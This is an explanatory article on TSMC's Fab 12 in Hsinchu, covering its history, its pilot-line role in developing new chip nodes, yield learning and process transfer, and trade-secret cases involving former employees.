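# TSMC's Fab 12 in Hsinchu and its role in developing new chip processes

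## What Fab 12 is and how the site grew

Fab 12 is a chip factory in Hsinchu Science Park, in north-western Taiwan. Its owner, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), manufactures chips that other companies design, and has its headquarters at the same address as part of the factory. Fab 12 has made chips for customers since 2001. For about two decades, TSMC also developed new manufacturing processes there before using them at its other factories, so Fab 12 became known as the company's pilot line. In 2023 TSMC opened a separate research centre elsewhere in the park and began moving its researchers there, so that description may no longer fit as well.

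Fab 12 matters beyond Hsinchu because its owner, TSMC, is so large. In its filing for 2023 with the US securities regulator, TSMC put its share of the world's semiconductor output, excluding memory chips, at 28% by value. It makes processors for phones and servers, and accelerators for artificial intelligence.

### Foundries, fabs and pilot lines

A chip begins as a small patch of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines add conducting, insulating and semiconducting layers to the wafer one at a time, patterning each, until it carries many copies of the same circuit. A fab is the factory where this happens. Its machines stand in a cleanroom, where filters keep the air almost free of dust, because one particle in the wrong spot can ruin a chip. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work.

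The fabs that TSMC opened in Hsinchu in the mid and late 1990s use wafers 200mm (8 inches) across, while Fab 12 uses 300mm (12-inch) wafers. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so each pass through the machines can produce more than twice as many chips.

TSMC, founded in 1987, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. It sells no chips of its own that would compete with its customers' products. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Customers pay for access to a process, which is a full sequence of steps, with machine settings for each, that reliably turns a design into working chips. Processes come in generations, or nodes, with labels such as 3nm or N2. The label once gave the size of a feature on the chip in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but it no longer corresponds to any physical measurement.

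TSMC introduces a new node every two or three years. Volume production, meaning regular output for customers at a commercial yield, began at 5nm in 2020, 3nm in 2022 and 2nm in 2025. A16 and A14 are in development. Customers who want the fastest or most power-efficient chips have good reason to choose the foundry with the best process. A foundry that stopped developing new processes would lose that business, though it would keep its older business for a while. TSMC spent about NT$246 billion on research and development in 2025, or 6.5% of its revenue.

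A foundry needs a pilot line, a small production line on which engineers get a new process working before volume production. This takes many trial wafers, because engineers repeatedly change a setting, such as a temperature or an exposure, and measure the results. Running these trials on a line full of customers' wafers would use machine time that the foundry could sell, and a changed setting could spoil customers' chips. Engineers can't rely on laboratory trials either, because a recipe that works on a bench may fail on production machines and full-size wafers.

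TSMC distinguishes centralised research, which is mainly about new processes and new ways of packaging chips, from research at individual fabs, which mostly improves existing manufacturing processes. Fab 12 could therefore lose the development of new nodes and still employ many engineers who improve existing ones.

### The first building

TSMC broke ground on Fab 12 in December 1999. RF Globalnet's *TSMC Breaks Ground for First 12-in. Fab* (1999), a trade-press notice sourced from TSMC, describes the company's plans at the time. The main structure was to be finished by the end of 2000, followed by the cleanroom. Machines would move in during 2001, and mass production would start in early 2002. At full size, the fab would process 25,000 wafers a month and make logic chips, memory and chipsets.

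Fab 12 was to start with pilot runs at 0.15 and 0.13 micron (150nm and 130nm) and then move to 0.1 micron. TSMC also planned to set aside some additional capacity for research and development on the 0.1 micron process and its successors, but did not state how much. Research was therefore part of the plan for Fab 12 from the outset, though the notice is evidence only of what TSMC intended.

TSMC shared a 40-hectare plot with Vanguard International Semiconductor, an affiliate that was planning its own 300mm fab on a different timetable. The two companies were considering a joint plant design that would let them help each other with production capacity, facilities engineering, and the manufacture of both logic chips and DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

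Production seems to have begun a little ahead of plan. TSMC's *Form 20-F* for 2020, the annual report it files in the United States, lists 2001 as the year Fab 12 started commercial production. The two dates need not conflict, since a fab can ship its first commercial wafers some months before it reaches mass production. In a timeline of its history, TSMC calls the first building "the world's first full-scale 12-inch fab", though this depends on what counts as full-scale.

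### Two addresses and at least six phases

TSMC's *Contact Information* for 2025 lists Fab 12 at two addresses in Hsinchu Science Park. Fab 12A shares 8 Li-Hsin Road 6 with the corporate headquarters, and Fab 12B is at 168 Park Avenue 2. TSMC also divides Fab 14 and Fab 18, both in the Southern Taiwan Science Park in Tainan, into A and B. Fab 15 in Taichung had a single entry in 2014 but was later split the same way. In its US filings, the company still treats Fab 12 as one factory, with a single line and a single starting year.

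TSMC built and equipped Fab 12 in phases, each a building or module with its own cleanroom. Building this way lets a chipmaker add capacity as orders arrive and put the newest machines into the newest building. The table below lists the phases in the order they opened. Only the first date comes directly from a filing. The others are estimates based on where each phase appears in TSMC's timeline, next to events whose year is known.

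| Phase | Start of production | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2001 | TSMC's US filings |
| 2 and 3 | about 2004 | Between the openings of TSMC's Shanghai fab and of Fab 14, both in 2004 |
| 4 | about 2009 | Just before the board made Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, chief executive again |
| 5 | 2012 at the latest | After Phase 4 and before the opening of Fab 15 in 2012 |
| 6 | between 2012 and 2016 | After the opening of Fab 15; the timeline ends in 2016 |
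| 7 | uncertain | In the title of a land lease that TSMC filed with its report for 2020 |

The evidence is weakest for Phase 7. A lease shows that TSMC had land for it, but not whether or when a production line started there.

TSMC rents its land in the park from the Hsinchu Science Park Administration, and the leases also give some evidence of where each phase stands. One lease in the 2020 filing covers "Fab 12 and Corporate Headquarters (Phase II)", which places Phase 2 at the headquarters address and so in Fab 12A. Two others cover Phases 5, 6 and 7 together and do not mention the headquarters. This is consistent with those phases being in Fab 12B, but the lease titles do not confirm it.

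TSMC added phases to Fab 12 until it became a Gigafab, the company's trademark for its largest 300mm fabs. A Gigafab has a capacity of more than 100,000 wafers a month, compared with about 25,000 for a "mega" fab and about 10,000 for a "mini" one. The factory planned in 1999 would have been a mega fab, so the Gigafab label implies that its capacity has since at least quadrupled. However, the label indicates a size class, not Fab 12's actual monthly output. TSMC publishes a combined capacity figure for its Gigafabs, which passed 13 million wafers a year in 2025.

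TSMC's list of Gigafabs varies between its publications. In its report for 2024, TSMC named four: Fabs 12, 14, 15 and 18. On its website it now lists six, adding Fab 20 in Hsinchu and Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, but in the company profile in its report for 2025 it still counted four, without naming them. Fab 12 is on both the 2024 list and the website list.

TSMC coordinates Fab 12 and its other Gigafabs through one central system, the "super manufacturing platform". It expects the system to keep quality consistent across fabs and to spread what engineers learn about yield faster. It also expects lower costs for requalifying products, which means checking that a chip still meets its specification after a change in how or where it is made.

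### The research centre moves out

In 2014, TSMC's address list had a single entry for "R&D Center & Fab 12B" at the Park Avenue address. TSMC's *Contact Information* for 2022 has the same joint entry. The 2025 list has separate entries for Fab 12B and a "Global R&D Center" at 168 Kehuan Road.

The change in the address list matches a move that TSMC announced publicly. The list alone would be weak evidence, because it only records where a department receives its post, and a company can rename a building without moving any machines. On 28 July 2023 the company inaugurated its global research and development centre in Hsinchu, which TSMC (2023) described as "the new home for TSMC's R&D Organization". The building has 300,000 square metres of floor space, about as much as 42 football pitches. Research staff were already moving in, and the company expected the building to be ready for its full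 staff of more than 7,000 by September 2023.

When the center opened, 2,200 of the planned 7,000 people were already working there, according to a company figure reported by Wang (2023) in *TSMC opens new global R&D center*.

One group of researchers at the centre develops the leading manufacturing processes, from the 2nm generation onwards. Fab 12 had built its reputation on this kind of work. Another group explores new materials and transistor structures, which may take much longer to reach a factory or never reach one. At the centre's opening, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, spoke of 2nm, 1.4nm and smaller technologies.

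The occasion was also partly political, because TSMC was building fabs in the United States and Japan and considering one in Germany, and people in Taiwan worried that it might stop developing at home. Wang reported that C.C. Wei, the chief executive, presented the centre as proof that the company would keep its roots in Taiwan. The research stayed in Hsinchu after the move.

The new research centre, like the old one, has a production fab next door. The old centre shared an address with Fab 12B, and TrendForce describes the new one as adjacent to Fab 20, at 1 Kehuan Road, which is one of TSMC's two new 2nm factories in Taiwan. The land TSMC leases in Hsinchu for its headquarters and fabs grew from about 814,000 square metres at the start of 2021 to about 1.28 million three years later, though the company counted seven fabs on it both times. TSMC does not break the increase down by site, but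 the research centre and Fab 20, which was not yet included in the count, probably account for much of it.

It is harder to establish how much research capacity remains at Fab 12. In its announcement, TSMC wrote about people and their workplaces but did not mention a cleanroom in the new building or any transfer of machines from Fab 12. Installed production equipment is slower and more expensive to move than researchers' offices, and engineers with desks on Kehuan Road could in principle still run trial wafers at Fab 12 on Park Avenue. Some research almost certainly continues at Fab 12 in any case, because TSMC's fabs do their own work on improving processes.

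TSMC's table of fabs lists the most advanced node each fab has in volume production. For Fab 12, the entry was 7nm at the end of 2020 and 3nm at the end of 2023. At the end of 2024 it was 40nm, a node many generations older. Fabs do not normally return to older nodes. Perhaps the advanced wafers of earlier years came from lines that existed mainly for development, and TSMC stopped using those lines for customers, or stopped counting them, after the researchers left. The table has no note on the change, and it covers only volume production, so it would not include a line that runs only trial wafers.

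## How a new process moves from the development line to mass production

TSMC makes trial wafers on a new node for years before customers can buy chips made on it in volume, and it always has several nodes at different stages. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC described starting volume production at 2nm, preparing A16 for risk production (early production before a process is fully proven), and setting up the first complete process for A14. Its researchers were already studying transistors for later nodes. The stages overlap, and engineers often return to an earlier one when something goes wrong.

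An older TSMC document, *Technology Leadership*, covers the middle stages in more detail. It is the company's account of its research in 2012, when 20nm was close to production and 16nm had just begun.

### From early research to a baseline

Early research narrows the candidate materials, transistor shapes and machines to those the next node will use. TSMC's long-term transistor research looks 8 to 10 years ahead. In 2025 the company presented transistors in which the current flows through carbon nanotubes or through films a few atoms thick. Many such candidates never reach a factory. A material may perform well in a single transistor but be impossible to deposit evenly across a 300mm wafer, or it may not survive the heat of later steps.

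Sometimes the obstacle to mass production is a machine. In 2012 TSMC had a test version of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine at Fab 12. Lithography uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and EUV's shorter wavelength allows finer patterns. Engineers used the machine to develop patterns for 10nm and 7nm, but its light source was too weak for mass production, which required more than 100 wafers an hour. TSMC therefore kept using its older machines to make finer patterns. It first used EUV in mass production in 2019, for an enhanced version of 7nm.

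After making the main choices, engineers set up a baseline, which is one complete sequence of steps with a fixed setting for each. They need it for comparison, because if ten settings change between two batches of wafers, nobody can tell which change helped. Customers also design their chips for the baseline, using design rules from TSMC, such as the minimum distance between two wires, and models that predict how the transistors will behave electrically.

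A baseline can fail because steps that work on their own interfere with each other. For example, heat from a late step may damage a layer from an early one. Corrections late in development are expensive because a change to the transistor can make the models wrong and force customers to redesign their chips.

### Test chips and yield

Engineers then make test chips on the baseline. In 2012 TSMC completed three kinds of test design for 20nm: one for developing the process, one for reducing defects, and one that resembled a real product and included a processor core designed by the British company Arm.

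Much of the early testing uses arrays of SRAM, the fast memory built into processor chips. An array repeats one small cell millions of times, and each cell has an address, so when one fails, engineers know exactly where to look for the defect. The rest of a processor has less regular patterns, which can fail in ways that SRAM arrays don't reveal. A test chip that resembles a product can expose those failures.

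The next task is to raise the yield. A simple formula relates it to defect density:

Y = exp(−A × D0)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip in square centimetres, and D0 is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. The formula assumes that these defects land at random and independently, and that any one of them ruins the chip it lands on. A chip has A × D0 defects on average, and the exponential gives the probability that it has none.

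The table applies the formula to illustrative numbers. A 300mm wafer fits roughly 640 chips of 1 square centimetre or 64 chips of 8 square centimetres, after allowing for waste at the round edge.

| Chip area | D0 | Yield | Working chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.5 | 61% | about 390 |
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | about 580 |
| 8 cm² | 0.5 | 2% | about 1 |
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | about 29 |

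At the higher defect density, small chips could already be commercially viable, while a maker of large chips would get about one working chip per wafer. This is one reason phone processors, which are close to the smaller size, often use a new node before the largest AI accelerators do.

Real yields can be higher than the formula predicts because defects tend to cluster, which spoils fewer chips than if they were spread evenly. Designers also add spare circuits to large chips so that some defects do no harm. Yields can also be lower, because the formula leaves out systematic faults, such as a pattern that prints badly on every wafer. These faults often cause most of the losses early in development.

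### Why learning takes dedicated capacity

Engineers raise yield in cycles. They process a batch of wafers, find the defects, make a change and process another batch. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, which can take around three months. If each batch has to wait for the results of the one before, a team completes only about four cycles a year.

As another illustration, suppose that D0 starts at 0.5 and each cycle removes 30% of the remaining defects. After four cycles, D0 is 0.12 and a chip of 8 square centimetres yields 38%. If the team could finish each cycle in two months instead, it would complete six in the year, lowering D0 to 0.06 and raising the yield to 62%.

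Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting for machines. A foundry that reserves machines for development can therefore process trial wafers faster and run several experiments at once. Engineers can also save time by running only the part of the process they want to study. In 2012, TSMC automated its pilot runs in lithography to shorten the cycle time for memory development and yield learning.

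### Reliability tests, risk production and transfer

A chip that works when it leaves the fab may still fail after two years in a phone. Reliability engineers run sample chips at high temperature and voltage to reproduce years of wear in weeks or months. They look for insulating layers that break down and for wires that thin out as the current gradually moves their metal. If the samples pass, the process qualifies for customers' products. If they fail, the fix may change the baseline process, and engineers then have to repeat some earlier tests. TSMC finished this qualification for 2nm in 2025.

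Customers try out a new process before TSMC has qualified it. TSMC runs shared wafers, known as shuttles, on which several customers place test designs and split the cost. In 2012 it ran two shuttles for 20nm, and more than ten customers used them to check circuit blocks that they planned to reuse in full products.

In risk production, TSMC makes complete customer designs while the process still has known problems. Customers get early chips to test but accept that many may not work. TSMC gets a larger sample of wafers, which can reveal faults too rare to show up in a few dozen. Risk production has often come about a year before volume production. For 20nm, risk production was due in early 2013, and volume production followed in 2014. For 5nm, TSMC reported risk production in 2019, and volume production began in 2020.

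The development line is too small to supply the market, so TSMC has to transfer the process to a volume fab. It sends the recipes, machine settings and some of the engineers to the new site. Two machines of the same model never behave identically, and a small difference in temperature or gas flow can lower the yield. The receiving fab therefore adjusts its machines, and the transfer succeeds when both its wafers and its yield match those of the development line.

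Volume production then depends on orders and on having enough machines installed. It can still go wrong if machines drift from their settings or new ones arrive late. Engineers continue learning how to improve yield, with data from far more wafers.

### What Fab 12 did for each node

TSMC rarely names the building where it developed a node. Its clearest statement is in its annual report for 2020, where it wrote that it had built additional capacity at Fab 12 for research on leading-edge processes and that this capacity was supporting 3nm, 2nm and beyond. A year earlier, TSMC had described similar capacity for the same nodes without clearly saying which fab it was in.

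| Node | Fab 12's role in development | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| 20nm | Probable main site | Began in 2014; planned first for Fab 12 Phase 6 |
| 16nm | Probable main site | Began in 2015; Fabs 12 and 14 both had it by the end of that year |
| 7nm | Early EUV patterning work in 2012 | Fabs 12 and 15 both had it by the end of 2019 |
| 5nm | Probable main site | Began at Fab 18 in 2020 |
| 3nm | Research capacity, confirmed by TSMC | Began in 2022; Fabs 12 and 18 both had it by the end of 2023 |
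| 2nm | Research capacity, confirmed by TSMC; reports place the later pilot line at Fab 20 | Began in late 2025 at Fabs 20 and 22 |

"Probable" in the table is an inference from Fab 12's disclosed research work on neighbouring nodes.

TSMC planned to keep the first volume production of 20nm chips at Fab 12, in a new building called Phase 6. The company's research centre was on the same site, so the process and its engineers would not have far to move. For 5nm, TSMC instead built Fab 18 in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, as the volume fab. By early 2021, production there was increasing, and Fab 12's research capacity had shifted to 3nm and 2nm.

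The next table sets Fab 12's entries in TSMC's US filings beside the newest node that the company had in volume production.

| End of year | Fab 12 | Newest TSMC node in volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16nm | 16nm |
| 2019 | 7nm | 7nm |
| 2020 | 7nm | 5nm |
| 2021 | 5nm | 5nm |
| 2023 | 3nm | 3nm |
| 2024 | 40nm | 3nm |

Up to 2023, Fab 12 was at TSMC's newest node or one node behind, but this is little indication of how much it produced. TSMC states no minimum output for listing a fab under a node, so a line that sold a few thousand 3nm wafers might be listed the same way as all of Fab 18.

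The entry fell to 40nm in TSMC's filing for 2024, so every process newer than 40nm must have left Fab 12's volume production, or at least TSMC's count of it, within a year. Removing so many working lines at once would have been very expensive, so it seems more likely that TSMC changed how it used or classified them.

Since the filings leave out trial wafers, Fab 12 could be making 40nm chips for customers in one phase of the site and developing A14 in another. Its entry would be the same if the development lines had closed, so it doesn't show whether this is happening.

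### 2nm at Fab 20 and Fab 22

With 2nm, the pilot line seems to have moved. Around the turn of 2025, Taiwanese media reported that TSMC was running one at Fab 20, next to the new research centre, with a risk run of about 5,000 wafers. This was later than TSMC had expected in its reports for 2019 and 2020, which gave 2023 as the target for risk production of its first node beyond 3nm.

TSMC's own fab counts support the reports. In its filing for 2023, TSMC counted seven fabs on its leased land in Hsinchu. A year later it counted eight and wrote that it was operating nine 300mm fabs in all, but its table of fabs in commercial production listed only seven 300mm fabs. The extra fab in Hsinchu is most likely Fab 20, which was already operating but had nothing in commercial production yet. However, the counts don't show what Fab 20's machines were doing.

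The media reports put the yield of the trial production at just over 60%, which is difficult to interpret without the chip's area. By the simple formula, a 60% yield implies a D0 of about 0.5 if the chip is 1 square centimetre, or about 0.06 if it is 8 square centimetres, which would be excellent. TSMC had itself reported in 2024 that an SRAM test chip averaged a yield of more than 80%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since test memories are small and usually have spare cells.

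Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, but accounts differ on where. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported at the end of December that production was centred at Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan. On TSMC's results call in January 2026, C.C. Wei said 2nm had entered volume production at both the Hsinchu and Kaohsiung sites. The company's report for 2025 also described both as 2nm production bases, without ranking them. Both accounts could be right if Fab 20 did the pilot work and Fab 22 then made more of the early commercial wafers. TSMC's statements don't establish which fab was first.

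Output of 2nm chips was small at first. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the January call, 3nm brought in 28% of wafer revenue in the fourth quarter, 5nm 35% and 7nm 14%. These add up to 77%, the total TSMC gave for all processes at 7nm and below, so revenue from 2nm must have been close to zero. Since a wafer takes months to finish, a node can be in volume production for a while before it earns much.

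### Starting several fabs at once

TSMC planned a much faster increase for 2026, reportedly with five 2nm phases ramping up during the year. At the shareholders' meeting in June, TSMC (2026) referred less specifically to "multiple phases of 2nm fabs" in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

Bringing up several phases together gives customers more chips sooner, but engineers have less chance to fix a fault in one fab before the others copy it than they would in a gradual transfer. If five phases start close together, the same fault may spoil wafers in all of them, and TSMC needs enough experienced engineers for every building at the same time.

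Reports on the 2nm programme describe a method called "One Team", in which research engineers and manufacturing staff from the volume fabs work as one group before the process is finished. The aim is for the people who will run the process to know it already when production starts. They can also object early to a step that works on a development line but would be too slow or too sensitive for a large fab.

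The "super manufacturing platform", which coordinates the Gigafabs, may help in a similar way. TSMC expected it to shorten the time to volume production. In its report for 2025, TSMC described a manufacturing system that keeps process control consistent across its fabs worldwide.

TSMC has disclosed that it uses shared systems and what it wants them to achieve. Outside observers infer the rest, including how far an improvement at Fab 20 can pass directly to Fab 22 and how many months One Team saves. No published figures separate the effects of these direct transfers or of One Team from those of better machines or a larger workforce.

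A16, the next process, can reuse much of this work. TSMC builds it on the 2nm process and design rules, but moves the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer. A14 is a full new node and needs its own baseline, which TSMC's engineers were setting up in 2025 as they began yield learning. Full development was continuing in 2026, with production planned for 2028. TSMC has started building a fab for the A14 generation in Taichung, in central Taiwan, so at least part of A14's volume production will again require a transfer from Hsinchu.

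## What know-how is held in Hsinchu and how it travels

TSMC can buy the same machines for its A14 fab in Taichung as it uses in Hsinchu and still get poor yields at first. The machines come without TSMC's settings, and engineers need more than the settings to know what to do when a batch fails. TSMC's reliance on Hsinchu therefore depends partly on how easily it can transfer the knowledge held there.

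### Recipes, data, skill and suppliers

A recipe holds the settings for one step, such as a temperature, a gas flow or a time. Chipmakers keep recipes secret, so outsiders mostly learn of them from court papers. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *刑事裁定 114年度刑營秘聲字第2號*, a Taiwanese order on secret evidence, mentions some that TSMC wanted to protect, with information that fits in a short file: the material and thickness of a protective layer, and the ingredients and settings for a cleaning solution.

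The same order covers one kind of data from past wafers, the quality indicators for each of TSMC's fabs. If yield suddenly drops, engineers can search these records for earlier batches with the same fault and check which machine those batches had in common. Someone who copies only the final recipe doesn't get this history, which also includes the settings that didn't work.

Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese chipmaker that wants to start directly at 2nm, may show how much the history matters. In the opinion article *Chip competition is getting fierce*, Taiwanese economic researcher Liao (2026) points out that Rapidus has technology from IBM, government money and EUV lithography, but no large-scale production data and little engineering experience. Liao thinks that making a working prototype is only the beginning and that repeating it on every wafer is harder.

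Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully capture. If defects appear in a ring near the edge of a wafer, for example, the cause could be uneven etching, a badly spread coating or a worn part in the machine that holds the wafer. A manual can list these causes, but an engineer who has seen a similar ring before may know which to check first, and could save weeks of testing on trial wafers.

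Employees also find it hard to leave such knowledge behind when they change jobs. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), a law article on recent TSMC cases, gives the example of an employee whose team once made a mistake that almost ruined the company. If the employee joins a rival and sees the new team about to make the same mistake, even a well-meaning person will probably warn the team.

Some of the knowledge has always belonged to TSMC's suppliers. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron, for example, makes machines that etch wafers and others that coat them with light-sensitive material. Its engineers understand the inside of an etching machine better than TSMC's do, but TSMC's engineers know how the machine performs on 2nm wafers, in a process with a thousand other steps. Each company needs some of the other's knowledge to improve the machine.

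Hsinchu's share of the know-how depends on the age of the node. The first recipes and the records of failed experiments accumulate in TSMC's central research organization, while engineers in each fab learn more as they improve the processes they run. After several years of making 3nm chips in volume, engineers at Fab 18 in Tainan probably know more about running that process than the people who developed it. Hsinchu's share should be largest for A14 and later nodes, which no other site has yet put into production.

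### What 656,387 trade secrets amount to

Since 2013, TSMC has asked employees to register trade secrets in an internal system. By the end of 2025 they had registered 656,387, or about 50,000 a year. TSMC had given its annual Golden Trade Secret awards to 3,858 of these, about 0.6%. In 2025 TSMC extended a programme for finding innovative employees from chip manufacturing to advanced packaging.

The count shows that TSMC's staff write a lot down, which makes the company less dependent on any one engineer's memory. Registration should also help in court, where a dated entry can help show what the company knew and when. Under Taiwanese law, information is a trade secret only if it isn't generally known in the field, it has economic value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it.

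However, the number is a poor measure of how useful the secrets would be to a rival. One entry might describe a small change to a cleaning step and another a new way of building a transistor. Many of the older entries may be obsolete. TSMC doesn't break the total down by site, so the figure doesn't show Hsinchu's share. It also excludes skills that nobody has managed to write down.

### Senior researchers who joined rivals

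Liang Mong-song, a senior director in TSMC's research organisation, left in 2009 after 17 years. He had agreed to stay away from competitors for two years, and received shares worth NT$46 million for doing so. Soon after the two years ended, he joined Samsung, the South Korean chipmaker.

TSMC sued, arguing that what Liang knew would remain valuable until the end of 2020. Although his non-compete agreement had expired, a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015 because it accepted that he would inevitably disclose TSMC's secrets in a similar job. According to 章, this is still the only Taiwanese case in which an employer has won such an order on that ground.

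Liang came from TSMC's central research in Hsinchu, and many in the industry credit him with much of Samsung's progress at 14nm. Samsung began volume production at 14nm slightly before TSMC did at 16nm, the competing node. This suggests that one experienced researcher can help a rival a great deal, but Samsung already had large fabs and its own research staff. An order like the one against Liang requires only a threat of disclosure, so it doesn't prove that Samsung's process contained TSMC's secrets. In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry.

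The dispute over Lo Wei-jen concerns a newer node and an even more senior person. Lo spent 18 years at Intel before joining TSMC in 2004, where he became a senior vice president and helped lead research. In March 2024 TSMC moved him to a strategy unit, where he had no authority over the company's researchers. TSMC alleges that he still asked them for meetings and for information on processes in development.

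Lo retired in July 2025, aged 75, and told TSMC's general counsel that he was going to an academic institution. By the end of October he was at Intel. Press reports alleged that he had taken dozens of boxes of notes on 2nm with him. TSMC sued in November and asked a court to stop him from working for Intel or giving it TSMC's secrets. Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations had merit.

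Taiwanese prosecutors were still investigating Lo in April 2026, according to the news site Domino Theory. No public ruling has established that he took or disclosed secrets. 章 argues that his move to Intel isn't in itself evidence that he did, but thinks TSMC could probably get an order like the one against Liang. Enforcing it in the United States would be much harder.

Taiwanese law limits non-compete agreements to two years for most employees, which is about as long as TSMC takes to introduce a new node. By the end of a two-year agreement, the newest recipes an engineer knew may be a generation old, though the engineer's skill in diagnosing faults will probably stay useful longer.

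### The 2nm files and Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming, a yield engineer at Fab 12, left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for information on how etching machines performed. He wanted to help his new employer improve its machines and win orders for TSMC's 2nm production lines.

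In August 2023, in a meeting room at TSMC's Hsinchu headquarters, Wu Ping-chun opened a file on the 2nm process on a work laptop and Chen Li-ming photographed it with his phone. In May 2025, Ko Yi-ping opened another file remotely from a private home. A third employee, Chen Wei-chieh, used a colleague's password to get into the company database and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of what he found.

Those pictures included information on A14, TSMC's 14-angstrom process. 章, writing before the verdict, called it 14nm information, perhaps because the relevant legal category covers manufacturing technology at 14nm and below. The court described the information as key to keeping TSMC's lead. An employee with someone else's password could get it even though A14 was years from production.

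TSMC noticed unusual access to its files almost two years after the first photographs, and filed a criminal complaint in July 2025. Press reports cited by 章 attribute the discovery to software that flagged someone paging through documents at very regular intervals. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *刑事裁定 114年度刑國營訴字第1號* (2026), an order extending the detention of two defendants, lists TSMC's account and monitoring records among the evidence.

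In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) described these as the first convictions under the 2022 law on "national core critical technologies". The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million, suspended on condition that the subsidiary paid NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

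Chen Li-ming worked on improving yield at Fab 12, which is not necessarily part of central research. The published accounts don't name the departments of the other three. People well outside the small group that develops new nodes seem to have had access to the files.

When the case became public, Fortune (2025) asked whether it was connected to Japan's plans for its own chip industry. TSMC later told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its subsidiary, which suggests a narrower purpose. Tokyo Electron could use data on one etching step because it already understood the machine. The same photographs would be much less useful to a company that had to build the whole process.

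### An alleged plan to move engineers to China

On 20 July 2026, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, over an alleged attempt to take trade secrets to China. *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) and *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* (Liu) reported one defendant. Charlene Chen (2026), writing in the trade paper DIGITIMES under the headline *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, reported four. The higher number may come from the investigation, in which the authorities questioned three suspects and one witness.

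Prosecutors allege that between May 2023 and February 2024, the former manager planned a semiconductor materials analysis company in China with Ding Xiaohu, whom they suspected of running a Chinese spy network in Taiwan. He allegedly copied 21 TSMC documents on manufacturing processes and materials and took them home. TSMC recovered all of them before any technology reached China, according to prosecutors. Ding has since died. Prosecutors have indicted the former manager and asked for a seven-year sentence. Neither the process node involved nor the manager's workplace is public, so the case may have nothing to do with research in Hsinchu.

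The alleged plan relied more on people than on the documents. Prosecutors claim that the manager wanted to use the documents to show his expertise to Chinese investors and technical advisers, and that the new company would then recruit Taiwanese engineers. If so, he expected to need experienced staff even if he had TSMC's documents.

### Copying a process to Arizona

TSMC's fabs in Arizona show how the company transfers the same kinds of knowledge deliberately. It can send recipes, production data and experienced staff together, and ask its suppliers to set up the same machines. It sent several hundred American engineers to Taiwan for training, many of them for a year or more. Much of the training took place at Fab 18, the volume fab for 5nm. The 4nm process TSMC took to Arizona is an enhanced version of 5nm.

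The first Arizona fab started late. TSMC had planned to begin production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the specialised equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Volume production began in late 2024. Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC's US business, said the yield in early production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

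This is good evidence that TSMC can copy a proven process to another continent, but much weaker evidence that engineers in Arizona could develop a new one. The American engineers had a working baseline, years of data from Taiwan, and colleagues who had already seen most of the common faults. Engineers developing a new node have to find the baseline themselves, and they face faults that nobody else has seen before.

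The next table compares the two places, using TSMC's plans from around the start of 2026 for the later Arizona dates.

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 4nm | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| 3nm | 2022 | Planned for the second half of 2027 |
| 2nm | Late 2025 | Planned by the end of the decade |

The gaps also reflect construction times and customers' orders, so they don't measure how long a transfer takes. Because of the gaps, though, each process should be well established in Taiwan before it reaches Arizona.

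### Taiwan's limits on overseas fabs

Taiwan's government wants to keep the most advanced chipmaking in Taiwan. Under a policy known as N-1, a Taiwanese chipmaker's overseas fabs must stay at least one generation behind its newest process at home. In 2025 the legislature gave the government stronger powers to refuse or restrict overseas investments on national security grounds. Late that year, officials described a stricter rule, N-2, which would require a gap of two generations.

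The strictness of either rule depends on what counts as a generation. If 2nm is the newest process, N-1 allows 3nm abroad and N-2 allows only the 5nm generation, which includes 4nm. If officials count A16 as a new generation once it reaches volume production, N-2 allows 3nm as well. The rules therefore delay a transfer more than they prevent it. C.C. Wei has said that Arizona will eventually have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2nm and more advanced processes.

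In July 2026, TSMC announced plans to invest another US$100 billion in the United States, on top of the US$165 billion it had announced by March 2025. Taiwan's government responded that it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The effect of this stated policy will depend on which processes officials approve for the new fabs. Liao describes a similar division of work, in which Taiwan is the "learning center" for mass production and yield, while overseas fabs serve local customers and make supply more resilient.

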